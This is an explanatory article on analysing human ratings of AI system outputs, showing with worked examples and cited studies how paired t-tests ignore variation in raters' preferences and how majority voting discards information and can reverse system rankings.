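# Analysing human ratings of AI systems when raters disagree: where paired t-tests and majority voting mislead, and what to use instead

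## How human ratings of AI systems are collected and usually analysed

In human evaluation, people judge what an AI system produces, such as a summary, an answer or a turn in a conversation. Researchers depend on it wherever automatic scores track quality poorly, which includes most open-ended writing. They also use human ratings to check automatic judges (AI systems that grade other AI systems' output), so a mistake in analysing the ratings carries over to the assessment of the judge.

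A researcher usually picks a set of inputs, runs two or more systems on each, and has several people score or compare the outputs without knowing which system wrote which. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had systems such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek v3 write the next turn of conversations that professional writers had scripted. Five people judged each proposed turn. They used a 1–5 scale for how closely its content matched the writer's own next turn, a three-level scale for style, and a yes or no for whether the turn was reasonable.

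No single rating format dominates. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 on generating long-form text. Yes-or-no judgements appeared in 26% of the papers, pairwise comparisons in 22%, Likert scales (graded agreement with a statement) in 22% and other numeric scales in 21%. The studies were typically small, with a median of three raters and 170 rated samples among those that reported these figures.

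### Ratings as a table

Whatever the format, the results fit into a table of items, raters and systems. In an invented example, systems A and B each answer four prompts, and three raters score every answer from 1 to 5. An item is one prompt and its two answers.

| Item | Rater 1: A | Rater 1: B | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: B | Rater 3: A | Rater 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
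| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Mean | 4.25 | 2.75 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Rater 2 gives everything low scores. Statisticians call this tendency severity, and it is not evidence of which system is better. The raters also differ in how much they prefer A. On average, rater 1 scores A 1.5 points higher, rater 2 scores it 0.75 points higher, and rater 3 scores both systems the same. The average preference is 0.75, and each rater's departure from it is a rater-by-system effect. Items have the same kind of effect. A leads by one point on items 1 to 3 and ties on item 4, so item 4 has an item-by-system effect of −0.75.

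This layout is crossed, since several raters judge the same items. In a nested layout each rater has their own items, and every item gets one rater. Many real studies fall in between, with groups of raters who share a batch of items. The same 24 ratings could come from any of these:

| Layout | Who judges what | Raters | Items | Ratings per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | Raters 1–3 all judge items 1–4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
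| Partly crossed | Raters 1–3 judge items 1–2; raters 4–6 judge items 3–4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Nested | Rater 1 judges items 1–4, rater 2 items 5–8, rater 3 items 9–12 | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Subasic and colleagues' study must be partly crossed. They collected about 30,700 sets of five ratings and let no rater judge more than 2,000 turns, so at least 77 people took part and none of them judged every turn.

Authors often don't report which raters rated which items. Steen and Markert (2021) point out in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* that "100 summaries with three ratings each" could describe three people who rated everything or 300 people who rated one summary each. They surveyed papers from 2017 to 2019 that introduced a new summarisation system, and found that the papers fully described the design of only 26 of their 95 human evaluations. Steen and Markert's own experiment used a partly crossed design,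 in which they divided 100 documents into 20 blocks of five and gave each block a different trio of raters, for 60 raters in total.

### What the numbers are supposed to show

In the invented table, A averages 3.58 and B averages 2.83, a difference of 0.75. But evaluations are run to learn about more than four prompts and three people. The exact quantity of interest is called the estimand, and defining it includes specifying which raters and items it covers. It could be the average difference between A and B over all the prompts that users might send and all the people who might use the systems. It could also cover all those prompts but only these three raters, which could make sense if they were the specialists whose opinion matters. Chance in the selection of raters matters only for the first estimand, where someone who rates like rater 3 could have been selected instead of rater 1.

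If someone repeated the study with fresh raters and items, the difference would not be exactly 0.75 again. The standard error measures how much the difference typically varies across such repetitions (formally, it is the standard deviation of the estimate). The null hypothesis is that the systems are equally good in the population, so the true difference is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which takes more assumptions to calculate.

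By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Doing so when the systems are equal is a type I error, and a test that works correctly produces this error in 5% of studies where the systems are equal. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference when one exists. A study with 80% power for a half-point difference will miss a difference of that size one time in five.

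### The paired t-test

The paired t-test is the textbook way to get a p-value from a table like the one above.

1. Subtract B's score from A's within each rater and item. Rater 1's differences are 2, 1, 2 and 1; rater 2's are 1, 1, 1 and 0; rater 3's are 0, 1, 0 and −1. Subtraction removes severity, because rater 2's harshness lowers both scores alike.
2. Average the differences. Here $\bar{d} = 9/12 = 0.75$.
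3. Measure their spread and turn it into a standard error. The standard deviation is $s = \sqrt{\sum (d - \bar{d})^2/(n-1)} = \sqrt{8.25/11} \approx 0.87$, and the standard error is $s/\sqrt{n} = 0.87/\sqrt{12} = 0.25$.
4. Divide the mean by its standard error: $t = 0.75/0.25 = 3.0$.
5. Look up how often chance alone would give a ratio this far from zero. With $n - 1 = 11$ degrees of freedom (the number of differences that remain free to vary once their mean is fixed), $p \approx 0.012$.

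So A is better at the usual threshold. But in step 1 the researcher could have averaged over the raters first and kept one difference per item, which is just as common. The differences are then 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{4} = 0.25$. The ratio is 3.0 again, but with only three degrees of freedom $p \approx 0.058$, so A's lead is no longer significant. The ratings are the same, but the researcher now counts them as fewer separate pieces of evidence. The formula requires the differences to be independent, and several ratings from one rater are not independent.

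To compare more than two systems, researchers either run a t-test for each pair or use analysis of variance (ANOVA), a single test of whether any of the averages differ. One-way ANOVA, the simple version, makes the same independence assumption.

### Majority voting

Majority voting requires a label from each rater. Yes-or-no answers and choices between two outputs are already labels, but the researcher must convert scores into labels first. In the invented table, a rater votes for whichever system they scored higher, or for a tie if the scores are equal. The researcher then gives each item the most common label among its raters, discards the individual votes and counts the items with each label.

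Items 1 and 3 each get two votes for A and one tie, so A wins both. Item 2 is unanimous for A. Item 4 gets one vote for A, one for B and one tie, so no label is the most common. The tally is three wins for A, none for B and one item undecided, which doesn't show how close each vote was.

An odd number of raters rules out ties only when there are two labels. Haber and colleagues (2023) had three raters label each of 15,000 online comments. All three agreed on whether a comment contained an attack in 49.4% of cases, and two of the three agreed in the rest, so there was always a majority label. But for 3.9% of comments, the raters gave three different answers about which language the comment was in, and the researchers sent those comments to an expert.

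When raters' votes are tied, researchers can break the tie in several ways. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of human labelling in natural language processing, includes bringing in another rater to arbitrate, having the raters talk until they agree, and weighting votes by each rater's reliability. Researchers can also drop the tied items or count each one as half a win for each system. These rules can give different totals, so the rule used belongs in the write-up.

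### Agreement and its causes

Before they combine ratings, researchers often report how well the raters agreed. The obvious measure is the share of cases in which two raters gave the same label, but this share is high even by chance when one label is very common. For example, Kunilovskaya and colleagues recorded whether papers stated their raters' national origin, and pairs of them agreed 88.7% of the time. But almost every answer was "no", so two people who wrote "no" by default would have agreed about as often.

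Chance-corrected coefficients deal with this. The most flexible is Krippendorff's alpha, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same output and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect by chance, if the same ratings were shuffled across outputs. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. On the national-origin question alpha was −0.05. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For unordered labels it is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't; for scores it can be the squared difference, so that 1 against 5 counts for much more than 4 against 5. Alpha also copes with missing ratings, which partly crossed layouts always have.

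In the invented table, the average squared difference is 2.58 between two ratings of the same answer and 2.26 between two ratings picked at random from the whole table. Alpha is therefore $1 - 2.58/2.26 = -0.14$, which means agreement is worse than chance. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in severity, or how harshly each rater scores. Subtracting each rater's own average from their scores raises alpha to 0.26, which is low but positive.

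A low alpha shows that one person's rating of an output is a poor guide to another person's rating of it, but the averages for whole systems can still be reliable. Steen and Markert had raters judge the coherence and repetitiveness of summaries from four systems, plus the human-written reference summaries. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 depending on the task. They then split the judgements at random into halves with no raters or documents in common, and correlated the five average scores from one half with those from the other. Over 1,000 such splits, the correlation averaged between 0.91 and 0.98. These correlations are impressively high, but a correlation over five points depends heavily on the extremes. On coherence, the best system averaged 5.25 out of 7 and the worst 3.52, and almost any panel would rank those two correctly. The reference summaries and the third-best system, at 4.33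 and 4.17, were too close to separate statistically.

James notes that a high alpha can result from crude or biased guidelines, in which case raters are consistently measuring the wrong thing. There is also no accepted threshold for an adequate alpha. Labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" are assigned to numerical ranges, but researchers dispute the ranges.

Raters disagree for quite different reasons, and alpha lumps them all together:

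- Severity, as with rater 2.
- Use of the scale. Some people keep to the middle and others use the ends, and one person's 3 need not mean the same as another's. People aren't even consistent with themselves. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, cite a study of recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval. Ratings near the middle of a scale tend to be the least stable.
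- Ambiguous items or instructions. Even "Is there a dog in this image?" leaves raters to decide about wolves, toy dogs and a tail at the edge of the frame.
- Inattention, from fatigue or from flat fees per task that reward speed. Only 6% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read described any filtering of the data, such as attention checks.
- Differing values. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data labelling, point to evidence that people are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. They object to treating such differences as noise for a majority vote to remove.

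Better instructions help with ambiguity, and closer checks help with inattention. Neither would make raters with different values agree, and such agreement may not be desirable.

### How common the two analyses are

The best count of significance tests is now old. Steen and Markert's survey covered 95 evaluations in 58 papers. Researchers used t-tests in 16 of the evaluations, ANOVA in 18, confidence intervals in six, and some other or unspecified method in eight. The remaining 47, about half, had no statistical analysis.

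The large audits from 2026 did not record which statistical tests were used, so we don't know how common the t-test is now, but it is still in use. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, a literature review from 2024, lists t-tests and ANOVA among the standard tools and gives a comparison of therapy recommendations as one example. Other researchers compare paired ratings without a t-test. *HARPA* (2025), which presents a system for proposing research ideas, tests paired differences in expert ratings with a bootstrap (resampling the data many times) and with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences rather than their values.

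Majority voting is less common than its reputation suggests. About 30% of the papers in Mei and colleagues' sample described some way of resolving disagreement. Majority voting was the most common at 38%, followed by averaging at 24%. If the 38% is a share of those papers, roughly 11% of the whole sample used voting. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found a similar rate across 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers, with majority voting used in 14.1% of tasks from 2018–2021 and 12.0% from 2022–2025. About three quarters of the tasks had no reported resolution of individual items, a category that includes plain averaging, and under 1% kept the full distribution of labels. These shares are approximate because an AI system did the coding, and it matched the human coders' agreed answer on how disagreement was resolved about 80% of the time. Only about half of the tasks evaluated AI output; most of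 the others built data sets.

Some authors surely vote or average without mentioning it, so the true rates are probably higher. Mei and colleagues found that only 9% of papers reported a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval for the human ratings. They found no papers that used a power calculation to choose the sample size.

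## Why a paired t-test overstates the evidence

A paired t-test on the ratings in the invented table gave p ≈ 0.012 when the researcher pooled all 12 differences, and p ≈ 0.058 when the researcher averaged over the raters first. The researcher could also run the test after averaging over the items, which leaves one difference per rater (1.5, 0.75 and 0). The mean is still 0.75, but the standard error is now $0.75/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.43$, so t is only 1.73, and with two degrees of freedom p ≈ 0.23.

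Versions of the paired t-test differ in whether they treat a single judgement, an item or a rater as one independent piece of evidence. Splitting each rating difference into its parts shows what each version leaves out.

### What makes up a difference

Let $d_{ij}$ be rater $j$'s score for system A on item $i$, minus the same rater's score for system B. Then

$$d_{ij} = \delta + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

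- $\delta$ is the average difference over the whole population of items and raters, which is what the evaluation is meant to estimate.
- $a_i$ is the item-by-system effect of item $i$.
- $b_j$ is the rater-by-system effect of rater $j$.
- $e_{ij}$ is everything else, such as a lapse of attention or one rater's reaction to one particular answer.

The last three average zero in the population and have variances $\sigma^2_a$, $\sigma^2_b$ and $\sigma^2_e$. They are independent of each other.

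The subtraction cancels the rater's severity and the item's difficulty, so neither appears in the equation. But $b_j$ remains, because it is a difference between how a rater scores A and how that rater scores B.

Ordinary differences in taste can lead a rater to favour some systems consistently. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three Bangla speakers rated how well emojis chosen by eight systems captured the emotion of a sentence, on a scale from 1 to 5. One rater's score rose by about 0.33 points for each extra emoji and another's by 0.09, while the third showed no detectable preference for more emojis. The systems differed consistently in how many they used, with averages from 2.6 to almost 5 per sentence, so the first rater favoured the same systems on sentence after sentence.

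Now suppose $K$ raters all judge the same $N$ items. The mean of the differences is $\bar{d} = \delta + \bar{a} + \bar{b} + \bar{e}$, where the last three terms are averages of $N$, $K$ and $NK$ separate draws. The variance of an average is the variance of one draw divided by the number of draws, and the variances of independent terms add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{\sigma^2_a}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_b}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{NK}$$

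The middle term doesn't contain $N$, so adding items shrinks only the first and third terms. Each $b_j$ enters $N$ of the differences, but it is the same draw every time, and a rater who prefers A's style will still prefer it on the thousandth item. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) gives a good example of the same problem, in which a pet-food manufacturer compares two recipes using 56 carefully measured meals eaten by only seven cats.

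The t-test estimates the variance of the mean from the spread of its input values. If the researcher averages over raters first, the value for item $i$ is $\delta + a_i + \bar{b} + \bar{e}_i$. The raters' average preference $\bar{b}$ is the same for every item, so it shifts all the values equally and adds nothing to their spread. The t-test therefore estimates $\sigma^2_a/N + \sigma^2_e/(NK)$, which omits the middle term of the formula above.

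If the researcher pools all the judgements instead, their spread includes the raters' preferences. But the t-test divides the whole spread by $NK$, as though each judgement came from a new rater and a new item.

### A worked example

Suppose three raters score two systems on 100 prompts, from 1 to 5. This is close to the usual design. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) surveyed rating experiments from a 2019 conference and found that 57% collected three ratings per item and 69% used 100 items or fewer.

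Let $\sigma^2_a = 0.5$, $\sigma^2_b = 0.04$ and $\sigma^2_e = 1.5$. These raters have quite similar preferences, since the standard deviation of $b_j$ is only 0.2 points.

| Calculation | Variance of the mean difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all 300 differences | 2.02/300 = 0.0067 | 0.082 |
| Average per item, then test the 100 averages | (0.5 + 1.5/3)/100 = 0.0100 | 0.100 |
| True value, from the formula | 0.5/100 + 0.04/3 + 1.5/300 = 0.0233 | 0.153 |

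(The 2.02 is the expected variance of the pooled differences. It falls slightly short of 0.5 + 0.04 + 1.5 because the t-test measures spread around the sample's own mean.)

Suppose the systems are equally good. The pooled test is significant when the mean difference is more than 1.97 of the test's standard errors from zero, which is outside ±0.16. But the mean's true standard deviation is 0.153, so it falls outside that range about 29% of the time. The per-item test has a threshold of ±0.20, which the mean passes about 20% of the time. Both rates should be 5%. Likewise, a nominal 95% confidence interval from the per-item averages contains the true difference only about 80% of the time.

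In this example, variation in raters' preferences makes up 2% of the variance of a single difference but 57% of the variance of the mean, because averaging divides this source of variance by only three and the other two by 100 or 300. The problem can therefore matter even when raters' preferences explain little of the variation in individual scores.

Changing the size of the study changes the error rates in ways that may be surprising:

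| Items | Raters | True standard error | False positives, pooled | False positives, per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.153 | 29% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.120 | 67% | 60% |
| 100 | 30 | 0.083 | 54% | 8% |

With ten times as many items, the true standard error falls only from 0.153 to 0.120, and it can never fall below $0.2/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.115$. The t-test's standard error keeps shrinking towards zero, so a large enough study with three raters will almost always find a "significant" difference between two equal systems. Using ten times as many raters instead nearly fixes the per-item test but makes the pooled test worse, because the pooled test treats 3,000 observations on the same 100 prompts as independent.

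For the per-item test, the true variance is larger than the estimated one by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{N\sigma^2_b}{K\sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_e}$$

which is 2.33 in the original example. If every rater had the same preference between the systems, $\sigma^2_b$ would be zero and the per-item test would be fine.

### How much raters' preferences vary in practice

The example's value of $\sigma^2_b$ is an assumption, and the error rates depend heavily on it. Card and colleagues estimated the equivalent quantity in six real data sets with between 15 and 176 raters each. With all scores rescaled to 0–1, the standard deviation of raters' preferences ranged from 0.02 to 0.17 across data sets and systems. On a 1–5 scale that is 0.08 to 0.68 points, so the example's 0.2 is towards the low end.

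For their simulations, Card and colleagues chose one low-variance and one high-variance group of settings, and called the high-variance settings typical of most of the data sets. With 100 items and three raters, the formula gives a false positive rate for the per-item test of about 22% for the low-variance settings and 46% for the high-variance ones. These figures are rough because Card and colleagues measured preferences in the underlying data sets relative to the average of all the systems, and a preference between two particular systems could vary more or less.

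Researchers sometimes conclude that differences between their raters are not a problem after checking only severity. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025) fits a statistical model in which each rater has their own overall level. It estimates a variance of 0.0014 between raters, against 2.80 for the remaining error, and concludes that the raters were highly consistent. They may well have been, but raters can be equally harsh overall and still disagree about which system is better, and the subtraction in a paired test would have removed differences in severity anyway. In three of the six data sets that Card and colleagues analysed, the estimated variation in severity was zero to two decimal places, yet raters' preferences between systems had standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.13 on the 0–1 scale.

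### Simulated studies with equal systems

To measure the false positive rate, Steen and Markert fitted a statistical model to their own ratings of summaries. The model let each rater and each document shift the scores, both overall and for particular systems. They then set the true differences between systems to zero, kept the other effects at their estimated sizes, and simulated new studies. Any significant difference in these studies was therefore a false positive.

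Steen and Markert simulated studies with 100 documents and three judgements per summary. They varied the total number of raters from 3 to 300 by changing how many summaries each rater judged, and ran 2,000 trials of each design. When three raters judged everything, the tests gave false positives in about 40% of trials. With 60 raters, as in the real study, the rate was about 3 percentage points above the nominal 5%. It fell to 5% only when each rater judged a single document and the analysis averaged the judgements for each document.

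This matches the formula. If 60 raters share the work equally, $\sigma^2_b$ is divided by 60 even though each summary gets only three ratings. The 40% is higher than the 20% in the worked example, which suggests that preferences varied more among these raters. Raising $\sigma^2_b$ from 0.04 to about 0.135 would bring the per-item test in the example to 40%.

The t-test assumes roughly normal data, and scores from 1 to 7 aren't normal, which might seem to explain the false positives. A randomization test doesn't assume normality. It swaps the two systems' scores in a random selection of the pairs, recalculates the mean difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

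Steen and Markert ran this test too, and it failed in the same way. Each swap reverses the sign of one difference independently of the others. But if a rater prefers A, that preference shifts all 100 of the rater's differences in the same direction, and a different rater might have shifted all 100 the other way. Swapping them one at a time ignores this shared shift, so the shuffled means stay too close to zero and the observed mean looks more unusual than it is.

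Steen and Markert recommend either a mixed-effects model, which estimates the raters' preferences as part of the analysis, or a simpler test run on judgements averaged within groups that share no raters or documents with each other. The second option requires enough separate groups, which have to be arranged before the ratings are collected. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) resamples real ratings and likewise finds higher p-values when the analysis tracks how each rater behaves across items.

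### A real study with three raters

In simulations the truth is known, but the data are artificial. Sadab and Sakhawat's emoji study shows how the choice of test affects a real ranking. All three raters scored all eight systems on 290 sentences, giving 6,960 judgements with none missing.

Sadab and Sakhawat first tested all eight systems together with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation between the systems' averages by the variation treated as noise. The resulting ratio, F, is evidence of real differences when it is well above 1. When they used the leftover item-level variation as the noise, F was 18.6 and p was below $10^{-16}$. When they used the raters' disagreement about the systems instead, F was 0.59 and p was 0.76, so the systems' averages differed by less than we would expect from the raters' disagreement alone.

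A paired test over items found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of systems, or 13 after correcting for multiple tests. When the test used one difference per rater instead, none of the 28 was significant.

The second result, zero significant differences out of 28, is weak evidence that the systems are equally good. With three raters, a t-test has two degrees of freedom, so a difference has to be at least 4.3 standard errors from zero to count as significant. Such a test will miss most real differences.

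The direction of the raters' preferences is more informative. All three raters preferred the same system in only five of the 28 pairs, fewer than the seven expected if each had chosen by coin toss. The winner also depended on who was on the panel. Removing one rater changed the top system in two cases out of three, and Claude 3 Haiku came first with one pair of raters and last with another.

Based on the published variances, raters' preferences between two systems had a variance of about 0.135. With three raters, this disagreement alone gives a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{0.135/3} \approx 0.21$ points, while the gap between the best and worst of the eight systems was 0.34. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that with three raters, no number of sentences would bring the ranking up to the usual standard of reliability.

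These numbers come from one benchmark and may not hold elsewhere. Three raters are too few to estimate reliably how much raters in general vary, and these three were all university-educated and of similar age. Choosing emojis for a sentence also leaves a lot of room for taste. Raters who check answers for factual errors would presumably agree more about which system is better.

### Raters as fixed or random

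The per-item t-test does, however, have its proper 5% error rate if the estimand covers only these raters. Statisticians call raters a random factor if they stand in for a larger population, and a fixed factor if they are the only people of interest. With fixed raters, the quantity to estimate becomes $\delta + \bar{b}$, the average difference according to these people. Because this quantity includes the $b_j$, the term $\sigma^2_b/K$ disappears from the variance, leaving only the part that the t-test estimates.

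The same choice exists for items. In the worked example, the four combinations give quite different standard errors:

| The claim covers | Sources of chance variation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These raters, these items | $e_{ij}$ | 0.071 |
| These raters, all such items | $a_i$, $e_{ij}$ | 0.100 |
| All such raters, these items | $b_j$, $e_{ij}$ | 0.135 |
| All such raters, all such items | $a_i$, $b_j$, $e_{ij}$ | 0.153 |

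The pooled test's 0.082 isn't in the table. The pooled test has a false positive rate of about 11% even for a claim about only these three raters on new prompts.

So whether the per-item test is valid depends on the estimand. Specialists whose own opinions matter can count as fixed, but three anonymous crowd workers hardly can. One way to decide is to ask whether getting the opposite result from three other raters would count against the original conclusion. If it would, the original raters were a sample.

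Most papers conclude something like "human raters preferred A", which sounds like a claim about people in general. To support that claim, the analysis has to include the variation between raters. Three raters are too few to estimate this variation well, since the estimate has only two degrees of freedom, but leaving it out of the analysis doesn't remove it. With so few raters, it is more defensible to claim only that "our three raters preferred A" and to report each rater's average difference separately, so that readers can see whether the raters agreed on the direction.

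### The same argument about words

A similar problem arose in psychology experiments on language, which typically showed a set of words to a group of participants. Researchers treated the participants as a sample from a population, but analysed the results as if the words in the experiment were the only ones of interest. In 1973 Herbert Clark called this "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". According to Barr and colleagues, Clark argued that words have idiosyncrasies just as people do, so several responses to one word are not independent. The per-item t-test in AI evaluation has the opposite problem, since it generalises to new items but not to new raters.

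Clark's remedy combined two tests, one over participants ($F_1$) and one over items ($F_2$), into a single statistic:

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

With two conditions, each F is the squared mean difference divided by a squared standard error, so min F′ is the squared mean difference divided by the sum of the two squared standard errors. In the worked example, the standard error is 0.100 over items and 0.135 over raters, which gives a combined standard error of $\sqrt{0.100^2 + 0.135^2} \approx 0.168$. This is slightly above the true standard error of 0.153 because the items and raters standard errors both include the leftover noise $e_{ij}$, so the sum counts it twice.

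The double counting matters most when other sources of variation are small. Consistent with this, *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) reports simulations in which min F′ was very conservative when items or participants' reactions varied little. In the same simulations, the separate tests' error rates could be at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases.

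Many psychologists instead required significance in both tests. Forster and Dickinson found that this rule doesn't keep the error rate at its nominal level either. Each test allows for only one source of variation, so a chance draw of items can produce a significant result in the test over participants, and a chance draw of participants can do the same in the test over items.

Others replied that good experimental design makes the correction unnecessary. Raaijmakers and colleagues, as summarised by Schuurman (2011), argued that carefully matched or counterbalanced items greatly reduce the bias, because the words in one condition are then no harder on average than the words in the other. Comparisons of AI systems are already matched in this way when both systems answer the same prompts. But matching only removes differences in item difficulty, and subtraction only removes differences in rater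 severity, so the preferences $a_i$ and $b_j$ remain.

By 2013, mixed-effects models were common in the field, but Barr and colleagues found that many researchers were using them in a form that again produced too many false positives. Their simulations included a design much like a comparison of two systems, with both conditions tested on every item, 24 participants and either 12 or 24 items. They generated 100,000 data sets for each combination of settings. When there was no true effect, a test that allowed for participants' preferences but ignored variation between items gave false positives 18% of the time with 12 items and 14% with 24.

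A mixed-effects model that gave each participant and item its own overall level, but not its own preference between the conditions, had much higher false-positive rates, at 44% and 50%. Including those preferences reduced the rate to about 6%. The exact percentages don't apply to human ratings, because Barr and colleagues drew the variances at random from a wide range. Researchers also disagree somewhat about how many such terms to include. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, weigh the protection from false positives against the fact that extra terms can reduce statistical power.

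But the reason for the 50% applies to ratings too. Allowing for severity removes noise, which makes the standard error smaller. It doesn't remove the preferences that can make two equal systems look different, and the smaller standard error makes those accidental differences easier to mistake for real ones.

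## What majority voting discards and when it changes the result

A majority label doesn't record how close the vote was, so an output that two of three raters call harmful counts as much as one that all three call harmful. With averaging, the first would count two thirds as much as the second. Voting on scores also discards how strongly each rater felt. If two raters score system B one point higher on an item and the third scores system A four points higher, B wins the item even though A has the higher average.

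Majority voting leaves only one label per item, which avoids the inflated sample size of the pooled t-test. But if the same few people cast all the votes, a test on the voted labels that ignores raters has the same fault as the per-item t-test. Voting also changes what the evaluation estimates, which can reverse the ranking of two systems even with unlimited outputs and new raters for each output.

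### Voting as a threshold

Let $p$ be the share of the rater population who would call a particular output harmful. Three randomly chosen raters reach a verdict of "harmful" if all of them say so, with probability $p^3$, or if exactly two do, with probability $3p^2(1-p)$. Together,

$$V_3(p) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

For five raters the same reasoning gives $V_5(p) = 10p^3 - 15p^4 + 6p^5$.

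| People who would call the output harmful | Harmful by vote, 3 raters | 5 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 15.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Majority voting moves shares below one half toward zero and shares above one half toward one, and the effect grows with panel size. With a very large panel, voting labels an output harmless if 49% of people find it harmful, but harmful if 51% do.

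In the top and bottom rows everyone agrees, and voting loses nothing. Of course, a single rater would have given the same answer there.

### The loss when items are alike

If all of a system's outputs have the same $p$, and ratings of different outputs are independent, the researcher can work backwards from the voted rate to $p$, so voting only makes the estimate of $p$ less precise.

Near $p = 0.5$, raising $p$ by one point raises the three-rater voted rate by 1.5 points, because the slope of $V_3$ is $6p(1-p)$. Voting therefore makes differences between systems look larger, but it increases the noise by more. Over $N$ outputs, the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{N}$ for the voted rate and $0.5/\sqrt{3N}$ for the average of all $3N$ ratings, so voting increases it by a factor of 1.73. Information is proportional to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so voting keeps $(1.5/1.73)^2 = 75\%$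 of the information, and voting on 100 outputs is about as informative as averaging the ratings of 75.

For a panel of $k$ raters, the share of information that voting keeps is

$$\frac{V_k'(p)^2 \; p(1-p)}{k \, V_k(p)\,[1 - V_k(p)]}$$

where $V_k'$ is the slope. At $p = 0.5$ this is 70% for five raters, and it falls towards $2/\pi \approx 64\%$ as the panel grows. A researcher who pays five raters and takes a vote learns about as much as one who averages 3.5 raters.

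The loss is greater for rare labels. At $p = 0.1$, a three-rater vote keeps 32% of the information. Exactly one of the three raters objects to 24.3% of the outputs, and the vote discards those objections. Two or more raters object to 2.8% of the outputs, so the voted rate is based on very few cases. This matters for safety evaluations, where most outputs are usually acceptable.

### A reversal that depends on panel size

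Real outputs differ in how many people object to them, so a researcher can't convert a majority-vote rate back into an average. Suppose each of system A's outputs strikes 40% of people as harmful. Half of system B's outputs strike 60% of people as harmful, and nobody objects to the other half. On average, people object to 40% of A's outputs and 30% of B's.

| Raters per output | A, harmful by vote | B, harmful by vote | Looks safer |
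|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | B |
| 3 | 35.2% | 32.4% | B |
| 5 | 31.7% | 34.1% | A |
| 25 | 15.4% | 42.3% | A |
| Unlimited | 0% | 50% | A |

These are long-run rates, so the reversal isn't due to a small sample. Adding two raters per output changes which system looks safer, even though the systems and the rater population stay the same.

Which system is safer depends on what we want to measure. B is safer on average, meaning that users will less often see an output they personally find harmful. A has no outputs that most people would find harmful, so it is safer by that measure. A three-rater majority vote measures neither of these. Its 35.2% rate for A is the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen people would call an output harmful.

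With three raters there is a simple way to see how far voting has moved a result. Let $s_1$ be the share of outputs that exactly one rater calls harmful, and $s_2$ the share that exactly two do. Then

$$\text{voted rate} - \text{average rate} = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{3}$$

Majority voting rounds each $s_2$ output up by 1/3 and each $s_1$ output down by 1/3, so the overall rate doesn't change if the two kinds of split are equally common.

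In *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments was sexist, and they split 2–1 on 34.1% of them. Exactly one of the three raters said yes to 16.1% of comments, and exactly two said yes to 18.1%. Majority voting counts the first group as not sexist and the second as sexist. These changes nearly cancel out overall, so voting labels 42.3% of comments sexist, while the average share of yes ratings is 41.7%. They cancel out less well within the Moroccan comments, where voting raises the rate from 46.7% to 49.2%. It lowers the Egyptian rate from 34.8% to 34.5%, so the gap between the two dialects widens from 11.9 points to 14.7. People wrote these comments, but the same arithmetic applies when comparing the outputs of two AI systems.

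### Expert and crowd votes on the same items

A voted label also depends on who votes. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowd workers with screened experts on MultiPref, a public data set of 10,461 comparisons between outputs from six systems. Two raters from each group had judged each comparison on a five-point preference scale. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons, so Jha's main analysis used only the 2,885 where the two raters in each group gave the same label.

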